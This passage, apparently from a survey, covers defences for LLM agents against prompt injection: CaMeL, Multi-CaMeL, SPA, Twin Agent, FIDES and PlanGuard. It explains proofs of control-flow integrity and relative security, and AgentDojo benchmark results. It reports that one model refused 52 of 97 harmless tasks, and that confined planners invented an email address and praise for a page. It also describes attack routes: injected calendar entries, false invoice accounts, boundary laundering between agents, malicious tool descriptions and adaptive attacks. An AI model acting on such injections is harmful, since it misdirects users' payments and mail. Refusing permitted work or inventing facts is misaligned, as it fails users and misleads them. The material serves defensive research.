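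A planner can avoid this by asking for less information. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) describes some designs, including FIDES, that let an isolated model pass the planner a restricted value, such as a yes or no, or one choice from a fixed list. "Are there any entries today?" needs only a yes or no, which leaves an attacker very little room to influence the plan. However, a developer has to guess in advance which questions the planner will need to ask.

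### SPA: adapting between requests

Girrens and Wang's own system, SPA, is for agents that remember results from one request to the next. Suppose that on Monday a user asks such an agent to retrieve an invoice and keep its details, and an attacker has put a false bank account in the invoice. On Tuesday, the user asks the agent to pay it. The payment may go to the attacker even if the planner never obeys a hidden instruction and writes a sensible plan.

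SPA calls its planner once per request, before any tool runs, and never calls it again to revise the plan. If a check rejects the plan, the request fails. The planner can adapt only when the user makes another request. It then receives a description of each stored result, such as "invoice details, produced by Monday's request", rather than the result itself, and can write a step that retrieves the real value while the plan runs. The value keeps its original labels, so an account number labeled untrusted in one request is still untrusted in later ones.

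Before running a plan, SPA checks where every value could go. Each value has a confidentiality level C and a trust level I, and each tool has a limit on how confidential its inputs may be and a minimum for how trustworthy they must be. A value may flow to a destination only if

C(value) ≤ C(destination) and I(destination) ≤ I(value).

When a value depends on several others, it takes the highest confidentiality and the lowest trust among them. A model's summary of an untrusted email is therefore untrusted. The same rule applies to conditions, so if the plan copies in the sales team only when the calendar shows a client meeting, SPA treats that step as depending on the calendar. It rejects the step if the email tool requires trusted input, so it can prevent branch steering that ordinary control-flow integrity permits.

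This check is too coarse for the schedule task. SPA combines the labels of all the arguments to a call, so a single untrusted argument can make it reject the plan. If the company requires trusted input for emails, SPA rejects the honest plan, because the body comes from the calendar. If the company accepts untrusted input, SPA also accepts an untrusted recipient. CaMeL's policies can check each argument separately, so they can require a trusted recipient while allowing an untrusted body. Girrens and Wang list separate requirements for each argument as future work.

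### Twin Agent: short hints during the task

Twin Agent, designed by Hu and colleagues, gives the planner more freedom but offers a weaker assurance. It splits the work between two nearly identical agents. The Explore Agent reads everything, including untrusted data, but cannot perform privileged actions. The Safe Agent can perform them but never reads untrusted data directly. At each step, the Explore Agent looks at what the Safe Agent has done so far and may send it a short hint about what to do next.

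The hint can be short because the agents already share most of the relevant information. If today's calendar is empty, the Explore Agent only needs to write that the meetings are in the work calendar, which the Safe Agent can then open. Hu and colleagues limit hints to 100 or 200 characters, depending on the task. The system shortens or blocks longer ones, and a separate model blocks any hint that looks like an injection.

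The design depends on the empirical assumption that it is hard to find a short injection that both gets past this detector and manipulates the Safe Agent's model. Hu and colleagues made this assumption because attacks on the strongest recent models seem to need long texts. They don't assume that the Explore Agent will withstand injections, and in their tests an attacker could make it forward a hint of the attacker's choice. Some attacks eventually succeeded against the whole system, and Hu and colleagues state that it has no formal guarantee.

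A length limit also excludes long arguments better than it excludes false facts. An email address fits into 100 characters, so a false hint about where to send the schedule might do harm. Twin Agent is a reasonable choice for tasks like debugging, where a plan written in advance quickly becomes useless, but I would still want the orchestrating program to set the recipient of an email separately.

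### Why the guarantee fails in a hierarchy of agents

The designs described so far protect one planner. Many systems have several, because a main agent delegates to specialised agents that do their own planning. Peters-Gill and colleagues proved that running CaMeL in every agent does not, in general, give such a system control-flow integrity.

On the schedule task, a main agent might have a calendar agent and an email agent below it. The calendar agent returns the entries, and the main agent's planner never reads them. But the main agent's program inserts the formatted entries into a written request to the email agent. The email agent treats the main agent as its user, so its planner reads the whole request as trusted, including any instruction hidden in the entries, and may plan a call that nobody asked for. Untrusted data has become a trusted instruction as it passed between agents, even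 though each agent followed its own rules. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering and demonstrated it in a working system of three agents.

Their proof is about agents arranged in a tree. Each agent except the one at the top has a single parent, which calls it as a tool and acts as its user. The proof makes two assumptions about what users can ask for:

1. For any agent and any of its tools, some instruction makes the agent call that tool and return the result.
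2. For any agent, any two of its tools and any input to one of them, some instruction makes the agent call that tool with that input and then call the other with an input that depends on the result. The two tools may be the same, and child agents count as tools.

The claim is that a tree lacks control-flow integrity if it has at least two agents and at least one tool that returns untrusted data. Some agent A has such a tool. Since A is not the only agent in the tree, it has a parent or a child.

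If A has a child, the second assumption means that some instruction makes A call the untrusted tool and then send the child a request that depends on the result. The child plans from that request, so its plan depends on untrusted data.

If A has a parent B, the first assumption implies that some request makes A call the untrusted tool and return the result to B. The second assumption, with A as both tools, implies that some instruction makes B send A this request and then another that depends on the answer. A's plan for the later request therefore depends on untrusted data. In both cases, untrusted data has determined part of the system's plan, which control-flow integrity forbids.

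The proof shows only that at least one instruction exposes the system. Confining each agent separately still prevents attacks that depend on taking over the planner that first receives the untrusted data. A developer could also make the proof's second assumption false by limiting the main agent to a fixed menu of requests, though this would make the agents much less flexible.

### Separate channels for instructions and data

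Peters-Gill and colleagues propose Multi-CaMeL as the remedy, which makes the second assumption false in a narrower way. A call to a child agent has two parts, a message and a set of variables. The child's planner reads the message but not the variables, which its program can fetch by name while it runs.

For the schedule email, the message would be "Send the supplied text to the supplied recipient", and the variables would hold John Doe's address and the formatted entries. The email agent's planner could write its program from the message alone. An instruction injected into the entries would still reach the boss as text, but it could not change the email agent's plan.

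The parent's planner has instructions to put anything derived from a tool's output into the variables, but security does not depend on the planner complying. The interpreter tracks where the message came from and refuses the call if any part depends on a tool's output. It also keeps the tags on variables as they pass between agents, so a policy about who may read the calendar still applies when the email agent makes the call.

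This restores control-flow integrity because each child's plan depends only on its message, and each message depends only on trusted input. Replacing every call to a child with that child's plan, all the way down the tree, therefore gives one large plan that depends only on trusted input. Untrusted data can still determine which of its branches runs. For example, a parent may send one of two prepared messages depending on what the calendar contains.

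The argument assumes that the interpreter catches every dependency, but Multi-CaMeL extends CaMeL's interpreter and inherits its gap in tracking conditions. The proof also covers only trees. If two parents share a child that remembers earlier conversations, untrusted text from one conversation could affect the plan for another. Agents that write to a shared memory or talk to each other as equals may have no clear boundary at which to separate instructions from data. For these cases, Peters-Gill and colleagues suggest the general principle that information should not become more trusted just because it has passed from one agent to another, but they leave the proofs to future work.

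### Relative security: comparing an agent with one that never obeys injections

Control-flow integrity restricts which calls a system can make, but a permitted call can still reveal private information. The classical standard for secrecy, noninterference, requires that nothing an attacker observes depend on the user's secrets. This is too strict for many useful agents. For example, an assistant that answers meeting requests with the user's availability violates noninterference with each answer.

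*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) proposes a different standard, relative security. It compares the real agent with a reference agent whose model never obeys untrusted content. The two agents are otherwise identical, with the same plan and the same monitor, the software that allows or denies each call. The real agent is secure if an injection reveals nothing that the reference agent could not also reveal.

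The definition of a leak involves two runs of an agent, r₁ and r₂. The user's secrets are s₁ in one run and s₂ in the other, and the attacker sends the same input in both. The agent leaks the pair (s₁, s₂) if the attacker observes something different:

Input(r₁) = Input(r₂), but Observed(r₁) ≠ Observed(r₂).

An agent is relatively secure if the reference agent, starting from the same memory and trusted inputs, also leaks every pair that the real agent leaks. The attacker may send the two agents different inputs.

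That last allowance makes the standard usable. Suppose a user authorises an assistant to send their calendar to anyone who requests a meeting, and an attacker gets the calendar by hiding an instruction in an email that isn't a meeting request. Dongol counts this as secure, because the attacker could have got it by requesting a meeting. If the injection also makes the assistant send a password reset code, the agent is insecure, because the reference agent would not send that code in response to any email.

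Dongol proves that one simple defence works for every plan. As soon as the agent first reads untrusted data, the monitor permanently withdraws every tool that an injection could trigger. The proof assumes that each injection causes a single tool call, and that the times when the model follows an injection don't depend on the secrets or on the monitor's responses. It covers an attacker who sees the content and order of messages but not their timing. But the defence would also block the schedule email, which the agent has to send after reading the calendar.

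Human approval can allow the email safely if the user approves the exact recipient and text, because only that message can then be sent. If the user approves only the use of the email tool, an injected call can use up the approval first and send something else. Dongol proves that approving the exact message is secure against injected email calls, provided that the model doesn't obey injections forever and the attacker can't see when each step happens. An attacker who can see the timing may still learn whether a secret matches the approved text.

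In the dual LLM pattern without tags, the second model can copy the user's private notes into an answer that the planner then sends to an attacker. Tags like CaMeL's prevent this, but in Dongol's example the monitor also blocks the honest reply. Tagging only data also leaves branches unprotected. If a plan sends "1" or "0" depending on the second model's answer, the choice can reveal private information even though neither number is private. CaMeL's stricter mode, which Dongol has not yet analysed, is meant to prevent this leak by also tagging values with the conditions that control them.

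Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs, verified all of Dongol's theorems. This makes errors in the reasoning unlikely, but it can't show that the definition of relative security is right. Dongol points out a weakness in that definition. Suppose the reference agent lets an attacker guess a secret once and says whether the guess is right, while an injection makes the real agent send the whole secret. The real agent still counts as relatively secure, because for any two possible secrets some guess would tell them apart. A stricter version, uniform relative security, requires the attacker's input to the reference agent to be chosen without knowing the secrets.

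### What the proofs do not cover

All of these designs treat the user's request as trusted, but users may paste in web text that contains an injection. The planner then treats the injection as part of the request, and the guarantees protect a plan that the attacker has influenced. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest a partial remedy in which the program turns the request into a database query and deletes the request before a model writes the answer. This keeps the injection out of the answer, although it may already have affected the query. Simple mistakes are just as hard to catch. If the user has two contacts called John Doe, the schedule can pass every check and still go to the wrong one.

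The planner also reads tool descriptions, which the definition of control-flow integrity treats as trusted. An attacker can write a description to make the planner choose a malicious tool. SPA has an optional mode in which a model first describes the tools the request seems to need, without seeing the ones installed. The planner works from those descriptions, and a later step matches them to real tools. If that step finds no match, the request fails.

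A plan can also be bad without an attacker. If a plan mistakenly reads last week's calendar and the system follows it faithfully, the plan still has control-flow integrity. Dongol excludes the planner's correctness from his analysis. He also notes that a monitor that denies every call is relatively secure, so developers have to check separately that the agent completes its tasks.

The proofs also don't cover whether what a generator writes is true. An attacker who removes a meeting from the schedule email has added no call and learned no secret, so the system can satisfy both control-flow integrity and relative security while the boss gets a false schedule. Errors without an attacker have the same effect. In some of Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests, an agent could not find data for the requested dates or equipment and returned data for something similar. The parent's program was already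 written and continued with the wrong data, which a planner that could read the reply might have noticed.

The guarantees about data depend on people writing correct policies. Girrens and Wang treat the deployer's labels and tool policies as trusted, and acknowledge that errors in them can block safe work or allow unsafe actions. If an administrator marks a shared calendar as trusted when outsiders can send invitations to it, the planner may be allowed to read those invitations directly, and the proofs no longer apply to the company's system.

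## Security benchmarks: what confinement prevents and what it costs

A proof can rule out a kind of attack, but researchers need tests to measure how often attacks succeed against an unprotected system and how many ordinary tasks a protected one fails. They usually report the attack success rate, which is the share of test attacks in which the system does what the attacker wanted, and utility, which is the share of ordinary tasks the system completes when nobody is attacking it. The attack success rate means little without utility, because an assistant that refuses every request has an attack success rate of 0%.

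### How AgentDojo works

The usual test is *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a simulated environment with four suites of tools and tasks: an office workspace with email, calendar and files, the chat program Slack, a bank, and a travel agency. The 97 user tasks include summarising a day's appointments and paying a bill from a file, and some take as many as 18 tool calls. The current version also has 35 injection goals, such as emailing the attacker a security code or transferring as much money as possible. Pairing every user task with every goal in its suite gives 949 attacked cases. The workspace suite supplies 560 of them, so it dominates any overall attack success rate.

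For each user task, the benchmark includes a correct sequence of tool calls. Researchers use this sequence to place the injection where the agent will read it and where a stranger could realistically have written it, such as in an email or on a web page. The agent's calls change the simulated accounts, and when it finishes, ordinary code checks the result, such as whether an email was sent. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too.

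Researchers can also give an agent the attacker's goal as an ordinary request to find out whether it can achieve that goal at all, as *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes. Without this check, an agent may appear secure only because it can't complete the attacker's task. In the original tests, more capable models tended to be easier to attack, since weaker ones often failed at the attacker's task even when they attempted it.

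### Five models with and without CaMeL

AgentDojo tests a single agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues turned it into a multi-agent test, MultiAgentDojo, by dividing each suite's tools among two to four sub-agents and adding a main agent that delegates to them. In the workspace suite, the email agent has nine tools, the calendar agent seven and the file agent eight, so even the schedule email would need two sub-agents. This change alone hardly affected the difficulty. With no attacks and no protection, the five models tested completed about 68% of tasks on average in both versions.

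The experiment compared three settings: no CaMeL, CaMeL in each agent separately, and Multi-CaMeL, which also separates instructions from data when one agent calls another. It ran each model on all 949 attacked cases in each setting.

Peters-Gill and colleagues also measured utility on *AssetOpsBench* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), which has no attacks. The benchmark simulates an industrial site with four specialised agents for jobs such as monitoring equipment. One task is to list the sensors on a chiller that could reveal an overheating compressor. A language model grades the answers. Peters-Gill and colleagues used 112 of the 141 tasks because the data required for the other 29 did not exist.

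Each cell below gives three percentages: with no CaMeL, with CaMeL in each agent, and with Multi-CaMeL.

| Model | Attack success rate | Utility on MultiAgentDojo | Utility on AssetOpsBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 69.1 / 53.6 / 52.6 | 88.4 / 67.0 / 67.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 86.6 / 73.2 / 66.0 | 87.5 / 82.1 / 79.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1 / 0.5 / 0.0 | 78.4 / 38.1 / 24.7 | 81.2 / 64.3 / 48.2 |
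| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6 / 0.4 / 0.0 | 76.3 / 42.3 / 26.8 | 75.9 / 55.4 / 50.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 27.8 / 13.4 / 7.2 | 64.3 / 20.5 / 26.8 |
| Average | 12.9 / 0.2 / 0.0 | 67.6 / 44.1 / 35.5 | 79.5 / 57.9 / 54.7 |

Running CaMeL in each agent stopped nearly all attacks. Nine succeeded, five on GPT-4.1 and four on Gemini 2.5 Pro. All nine were cases of boundary laundering, in which one agent passes untrusted text to another as an instruction, and Multi-CaMeL stopped them all. In one case, the user asks the system to look at two people's websites and send them feedback on Slack. One website contains an instruction to send a link to somebody else. The main agent copies the page's text into its request to the Slack agent, whose planner then adds the extra message.

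The loss in utility was much larger than the gain from the last step. On AssetOpsBench, running CaMeL in each agent lowered utility by 21.6 points on average, and by 13.4 for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average and 0.85 for those two, but its effect varied widely between models. GPT-4.1 lost another 16.1 points, while Flash Lite gained 6.3. With only 112 tasks, each score has a margin of error of roughly six to nine points, so any one model's result is weak evidence.

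The results are less favourable on MultiAgentDojo, where using CaMeL in each agent lowered utility by 23.5 points on average and Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 8.7. The models that gained the most security also lost the most utility. GPT-4.1 went from obeying more than a third of the attacks to obeying none, but its utility fell from 78.4% to 24.7%, which means it failed about three out of four ordinary requests.

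Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without policies on data, such as a rule about who may receive the calendar, so fixing the plan was enough to stop these attacks. Adding policies would probably reduce utility somewhat further, because they can also block legitimate calls.

### GPT-5.5 and Fable 5

GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without protection, so the benchmark could not show any security benefit from confining it. Multi-CaMeL reduced its utility by 20.6 points on MultiAgentDojo and 8.0 on AssetOpsBench. Taken at face value, these results favor leaving a strong model unconfined. Nearly all of the 12.9% average comes from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

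Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that GPT-5.5 is immune, because the benchmark's attacks may be too weak. They cite a large public competition in which attackers had some success against every frontier model they tried. Still, the result weakens the practical case for confinement. The case for confining a model like GPT-5.5 must rest on the proofs, which hold however persuasive the injected text is, and on the harm that a single successful attack could do. That argument is much stronger for a system that can move money than for one that drafts meeting notes.

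Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, possibly because it associated features of AgentDojo with attacks. The 52 probably include every task it refused in at least one of the three settings, since it completed 67 tasks without CaMeL.

The refusals make it hard to estimate how much confinement reduces utility. If they count as failures, Multi-CaMeL lowers Fable 5's utility on MultiAgentDojo by 16.5 points. On the 45 tasks without refusals, utility falls only from 91.1% to 84.4%, a difference of three tasks. The refusals may also have lowered the 1.5% attack success rate, because an agent that declines a task may never read the injection.

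Peters-Gill and colleagues report that stronger models tend to cope better with confinement, though they acknowledge exceptions. Such a trend would help developers who expect to switch to better models. It is plausible, since a model that programs better should write better plans, but the evidence comes from two strong models that behaved quite differently. On AssetOpsBench, using CaMeL in each agent lowered Fable 5's score by 21.4 points, slightly more than it lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's, while GPT-5.5's score fell by only 5.4.

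### Twin Agent and CaMeL on the same test

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL as stopping nearly all attacks on AgentDojo with comparable task performance. Hu and colleagues found a much worse result for CaMeL when they compared it with their own design, Twin Agent. In Twin Agent, an agent that reads untrusted data sends short hints to another agent that can act. Within each test set below, all rows use the same model and attacks.

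| Test set and model | Design | Utility | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | No protection | 61.9% | 41.5% |
| | CaMeL | 30.9% | 0.0% |
| | Twin Agent | 62.9% | 0.1% |
| Software bugs with injections, GPT-5.2 | No protection | 61.2% | 97.0% |
| | Two isolated agents | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| | Twin Agent | 62.5% | 0.0% |

CaMeL completed half as many tasks as the unprotected agent. To save computing costs, Hu and colleagues allowed its planner only three attempts instead of the usual ten. But they give CaMeL's originally reported utility as about 35%, so having fewer attempts explains only a few percentage points of the gap.

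The second test set consists of 232 debugging tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs in public software, with malicious instructions in the bug reports. The bug report is both the untrusted data and the only description of the job. Under complete isolation, the agent that can edit the code received no information from the report and fixed no bugs. Hints of up to 100 characters restored the lost utility.

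Twin Agent's utility improved on three of AgentDojo's four suites but fell from 90.5% to 66.7% on the Slack suite, a loss that the overall result does not show. It also costs about twice as much to run as the unprotected agent on the debugging tasks. On a third test set, of 60 customer-management and finance tasks, it reduced the attack success rate from 10.0% to 3.3% with GPT-5.2 and from 26.7% to 3.3% with Gemini 3.5 Flash, leaving two successful attacks with each model.

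### SPA, FIDES and PlanGuard

The results for three other designs come from different models, attacks and baselines, so their scores can't be ranked against each other or against those above.

Girrens and Wang tested SPA, which checks a complete plan before running it, on the same 97 tasks and 949 attacked cases with a small model, GPT-5.4-nano. They did not test an ordinary unprotected agent. With a fixed plan but no checks on where data could flow, SPA had 53.0% utility, and attacks succeeded in four cases (0.4%), all on the same banking task. Turning on the flow checks stopped those four attacks and reduced utility to 29.0%.

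On these figures, the flow checks appear to greatly reduce utility while adding little security. About 53% of runs ended when the checks rejected the plan, typically because it passed untrusted tool output to a tool that required trusted input. Many ordinary requests, including the schedule email, need to do this. The checks are meant to prevent a payment to a false account number in a stored invoice, but Girrens and Wang acknowledge that the attack they used rarely tests this kind of delay. In a version of AgentDojo they built to spread each task over several requests, the checks reduced utility from 62.5% to 35.3%, and the attack success rate went from 0.3% to 0.2%. Differences this small may be scoring errors, since AgentDojo recorded two successful attacks against the checked version even though SPA had rejected both plans.

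SPA's option of hiding the installed tools' descriptions from the planner lowered utility even more. Utility fell to 14.1% without flow checks and 6.7% with them, mainly because the program could not match the tools the planner had made up to the ones available.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o and o1, two older OpenAI models. FIDES limits what the planner may do after reading untrusted data. It stopped every attack when suitable policies were on, but without those policies, practical attacks got through every planner tested, including FIDES. The result differs from CaMeL's because a FIDES planner may read untrusted text, so its security depends on the policies rather than on a fixed plan.

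FIDES hides untrusted data in variables until the planner needs it, which keeps more tools available for longer. With policies enforced, it completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used o1. These gains are over a simpler way of enforcing the policies, not over an unrestricted agent. With the policies off, FIDES's extra mechanisms reduced utility by 6.3%.

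A developer can also keep an ordinary agent and check its calls against a plan. In *PlanGuard* (Gong and Deng, 2026), a planner sees only the user's request and lists the calls it expects. Software then blocks calls to any tool not on the list, and a model judges calls that use a listed tool with unexpected parameters. Gong and Deng tested this on InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 attacks, using DeepSeek-V3.2. They told the agent to obey any command it found in a tool's output, so that the model's own caution would not hide weaknesses in the defence. The attack success rate fell from 72.8% to 0%.

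The list of tools was enough to reach 0% by itself, but it raised false alarms in 27% of cases on one part of the benchmark and 38% on the other. Adding the judge cut the overall false alarm rate to 1.49%. Gong and Deng did not measure how many tasks the agent completed, and a low false alarm rate does not guarantee high utility. InjecAgent is also a simpler test than AgentDojo because it gives the agent one piece of malicious data directly and does not test its planning. Gong and Deng identify another gap with the request "Pay the bill in the email". The planner can include a payment in its plan, but it can't determine which account number is right.

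### Why tasks fail under a fixed plan

Some tasks fail because the planner has to write code for tool output it has not yet seen. Peters-Gill and colleagues documented every tool's output format for this reason, so their results apply to well-documented tools. Their planners' code still reflected uncertainty about the formats. In one run, the Slack agent's program would have sent "Welcome to the team" if it had failed to read the message it was supposed to deliver.

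Good documentation does not help when the next step depends on what the data contains, and Peters-Gill and colleagues attribute most of the failures to plans made before seeing the data. Costa and colleagues give an exact definition of the tasks that avoid this problem. Let D be the set of all the data the tools might contain. For each possible case d in D, let S(d) be the set of action sequences that complete the task, where a sequence consists of tool calls and a final response. The task is data-independent if at least one sequence works in every case:

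⋂ S(d) ≠ ∅, taken over all d in D.

A planner that handles results only by placeholder names, and cannot inspect them, can complete only data-independent tasks, meaning tasks whose tool calls do not depend on what the data contains. Sending today's schedule to John Doe qualifies if the program can pass the entries along by a placeholder name, because the same calls work whether there are two meetings or ten. Completing today's tasks in a to-do app does not qualify, because one item might need an email and another a hotel booking. Conditions, loops and questions to an isolated model extend the planner's range, but only to situations it planned for in advance.

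The website task shows that a planner may invent information it lacks. To invite Dora to Slack, the system needed her email address, which was on her page. With CaMeL in each agent, the main planner guessed the address from the name of her website and got it wrong. In the Multi-CaMeL run, the program extracted the correct address, but the planner had written its feedback about her page in advance. The feedback praised the clean design of a page that, apart from the injection, consisted of two short sentences. Peters-Gill and colleagues count this run as completing the task. Utility scores can therefore overstate what a confined planner achieves, because checking that a message reached the right person may not catch an invented opinion in it.

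### What a fixed set of attacks cannot show

Debenedetti and colleagues intended AgentDojo's list of attacks to change over time. They point out that it is very easy to build a defence that stops any particular attack but fails against one designed to beat it. Against Twin Agent, for example, the standard injections never succeeded on the debugging tasks, but an attack that Hu and colleagues adapted to its design succeeded in 11 of 232 cases (4.7%). They repeated those 11 attacks five times each, and none of the 55 attempts worked. They attribute the original successes to the randomness of language models, but an attacker who can send the same email to thousands of users could still succeed against some of them.

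A score of 0% therefore means different things for different designs. For Multi-CaMeL, it is evidence that the software does what the proof assumes, at least in these cases. Twin Agent and an unprotected GPT-5.5 have no such proof, so a 0% score shows only that these particular attacks failed. Even for similar attacks, zero successes in 949 attempts is statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to 0.4%.

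The choice of the attacker's goals matters as much as the wording of the attacks. Fixed plans stop nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks without any rules about data, so most of those attacks seem to need an action the user never requested. An attacker who deletes a meeting from the schedule needs no such action. An assistant could fall for that every time and still have an attack success rate of 0%. AgentDojo also measures the share of tasks an agent completes correctly while under attack, which could detect some of this damage, but only if someone writes injections that try to cause it.

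These tests also put the malicious text in tool results and leave the user's request clean, so they measure how well a design keeps attackers from reaching the planner, but not what happens if an attacker does reach it. Wang (2026) argues in *PlanFlip* that a corrupted planner misdirects every later step, and that an evaluator built on the same model may miss the corruption.

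## Reliability experiments: when dividing the work improves the result

Even without an attacker, a planner can misdirect every later step by misreading the request or giving a generator too little information. Information can also be lost at each handover between components. But dividing the work lets several generators search at once and lets one component check another's work. To find out which effects are larger, researchers give different arrangements the same tasks and tools and compare the results.

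### How errors add up over a task

Suppose a task has ten steps that must all be right, and each step is right 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, meaning one mistake doesn't change the chance of another, the chance of getting all ten steps right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

If an added evaluator catches half of the errors and the generator corrects all of those, each step is right 97.5% of the time and the task succeeds about 78% of the time (0.975¹⁰). This fairly poor check cuts the failure rate from 40% to 22%. The benefit would be smaller if the evaluator also rejected correct work or if some corrections failed.

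A wrong plan breaks the independence assumption because it affects many steps at once. If the planner opens last week's calendar, the generator can format every entry correctly and the whole schedule will still be wrong. An evaluator that compares the email with those entries will accept it. In an extreme case, the generators never make mistakes, but 5% of plans are wrong and ruin all ten steps. Each step is still right 95% of the time, but the task succeeds 95% of the time instead of the 60% expected if steps failed independently, and checking the steps against the plan wouldn't raise that rate. A developer therefore can't determine from the reliability of single steps how often whole tasks will succeed, or what to check.

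Most systems have both kinds of error. The next table assumes that 90% of plans are right, a wrong plan always ruins the task, and each check catches half of the errors it is designed to find. These numbers are illustrative.

| What the system checks | Task success if steps are 95% reliable | Task success if steps are 99% reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% | 81% |
| Every step | 70% | 86% |
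| The plan | 57% | 86% |
| Both | 74% | 90% |

Checking the steps helps much more than checking the plan with the less reliable generators, but with the better ones, one check of the plan helps as much as ten checks of the steps. Reviewing plans therefore becomes relatively more valuable as generators improve, unless planners improve just as quickly.

### Five arrangements on six kinds of task

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest controlled comparison, covering nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Every arrangement had the same prompts and tools, and the same maximum number of iterations so that a team could not win simply by having more attempts.

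One arrangement was a single agent working in a loop. In the centralised arrangement, a planner divided the task among three generators, checked what they returned and could assign more work, for up to five rounds. (The paper calls this planner an orchestrator, but unlike the orchestrating program, it is a language model.) A hybrid version also let the generators message each other. The other two arrangements had no planner. In one, three agents debated as equals, and in the other, three agents worked separately and a final step joined their answers without comparing them.

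The table compares the single agent with the centralised team, averaged over the models.

| Task | One agent | Planner with three generators | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Finance Agent) | 35% | 63% | +81% |
| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 32% | 32% | 0% |
| Office tasks (Workbench) | 63% | 62% | −1% |
| Fixing software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 52% | 51% | −3% |
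| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 34% | 28% | −19% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 57% | 28% | −50% |

The simple average over the six rows is about 45.5% for the single agent and 44% for the team, so dividing the work had almost no overall effect. The differences between tasks were very large, though the bug-fixing and command-line figures are less certain because each configuration attempted only 20 of those tasks.

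Kim and colleagues looked at records of individual runs to explain the two extremes. To craft a diorite wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, put the diorite in the crafting grid and crafted the wall. The centralised team assigned one generator to research the recipe, which takes a single lookup, and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see. Only the third generator did necessary work. In the financial tasks, one generator could read regulatory news while others went through company filings and assessed the effect on operations, and the planner then combined their findings. A single agent had to do these tasks one after another and did not have enough room to do them well.

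The results seem to depend on whether the parts of a task can proceed without waiting for each other. Difficulty alone doesn't explain them, because the paper's complexity scores for the financial and Minecraft tasks are nearly identical, at 0.41 and 0.42. Those scores are weak evidence, though, because they partly reflect how badly teams did on each task.

Teams with a planner also did not always do best. Debating agents did better than the centralised team on web research and office tasks, beating the single agent by 9% and 6% respectively. The agents that worked separately did worst on Minecraft, completing 17% of tasks.

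### What the seventeenfold error figure means

Kim and colleagues report that agents working separately amplify errors 17.2 times compared with a single agent. The factor is 7.8 for debating agents, 5.1 for the hybrid and 4.4 for the centralised team. It is an estimate of the extra work caused by failures between agents, based on the text they produce during a run. Separate agents cannot give 17 times as many wrong answers, because the single agent already failed about half of its tasks. When Kim and colleagues instead compared the shares of failed tasks, the factor was about 1.1 to 1.3. The amplification factor did not predict performance on its own once they accounted for other measures, such as efficiency.

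Their figures for checking are more useful. In the three arrangements where agents check each other's work, factual errors fell by 22.7% on average, and by 31.4% on the financial tasks, where numbers are easy to verify. Errors rose by 4.6% when the answers were not compared. If a check removed 22.7% of the errors at each of ten steps, the 60% success rate above would rise to about 67%, well short of the 78% from a check that removes half of them.

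The planner was best at preventing omissions, such as forgetting a fact established earlier. These affected 8.3% of cases in the centralised team, compared with 16–25% for a single agent. But agents in a team can also misread each other's messages or disagree about who does what. These coordination failures affected 1.8% of cases in the centralised team and 12.4% in the hybrid, which suggests that letting generators talk to each other as well as to the planner causes more of them than it prevents.

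Teams are also less efficient. The centralised team took 27.7 turns on average, against 7.2 for the single agent, and achieved about a third as many successes per token. Kim and colleagues say that they matched the total number of tokens, which is hard to reconcile with that last figure. Adding more agents soon stops helping. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, performance peaked at seven agents and then fell. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) examines only token use, on application-building tasks, and finds that tokens per agent are lowest with about eight engineering agents. But total tokens, which determine what the user pays, keep rising as the team grows.

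### When one agent is already good enough

Kim and colleagues propose, as a rule of thumb, that adding agents stops helping once a single agent completes more than about 45% of the tasks. They call this their most robust finding, but the statistical evidence is weaker than that suggests. Their model has one term for how well a single agent does on a task and a second, which tests the rule, for how that performance changes the effect of adding agents. After they accounted for the similarity of results from the same benchmark, the second term was not statistically significant (p = 0.105). The first term still was, but it mainly shows that tasks that are easy for one agent are also easy for teams.

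The rule fits the financial and Minecraft results. It fits the command-line tasks badly, since a single agent completed only 34% of them and adding the planner still made the results worse. It also fails for office tasks, where the single agent scored well above the threshold and debate still improved the results slightly. Relative gains also exaggerate the pattern, because a score of 57% cannot rise by 81% without exceeding 100%.

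The statistical model correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87% of the configurations that Kim and colleagues held back for testing. But when they applied it to three newer AI models on web research, it wrongly predicted that the hybrid would do best each time. A developer would be safer running a single agent on the task first, then checking whether the failures come from parts that generators could handle separately.

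### Planning once or after every step

*Plan-and-Act* (Erdogan, Lee et al., 2025) tests a system that operates websites, comparing a plan fixed at the start with one that the planner rewrites after each action. For the request "Follow the top contributor of this GitHub project", the planner lists steps such as opening the contributors page, and the generator turns each step into clicks and typing. A fixed plan can only call for finding the top contributor and following them, but a planner that revises its plan can put the person's name into the next step once the page is open.

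Both components were versions of Llama-3.3-70B, an openly available model. The test was WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 tasks on simulated websites such as a shop and a discussion forum. The table gives the share of tasks completed with and without training for this kind of work.

| Planner | Untrained generator | Trained generator |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9% | 37.0% |
| Untrained, fixed plan | 14.2% | 23.6% |
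| Trained, fixed plan | 29.6% | 43.6% |
| Trained, new plan after each step | 44.2% | 53.9% |

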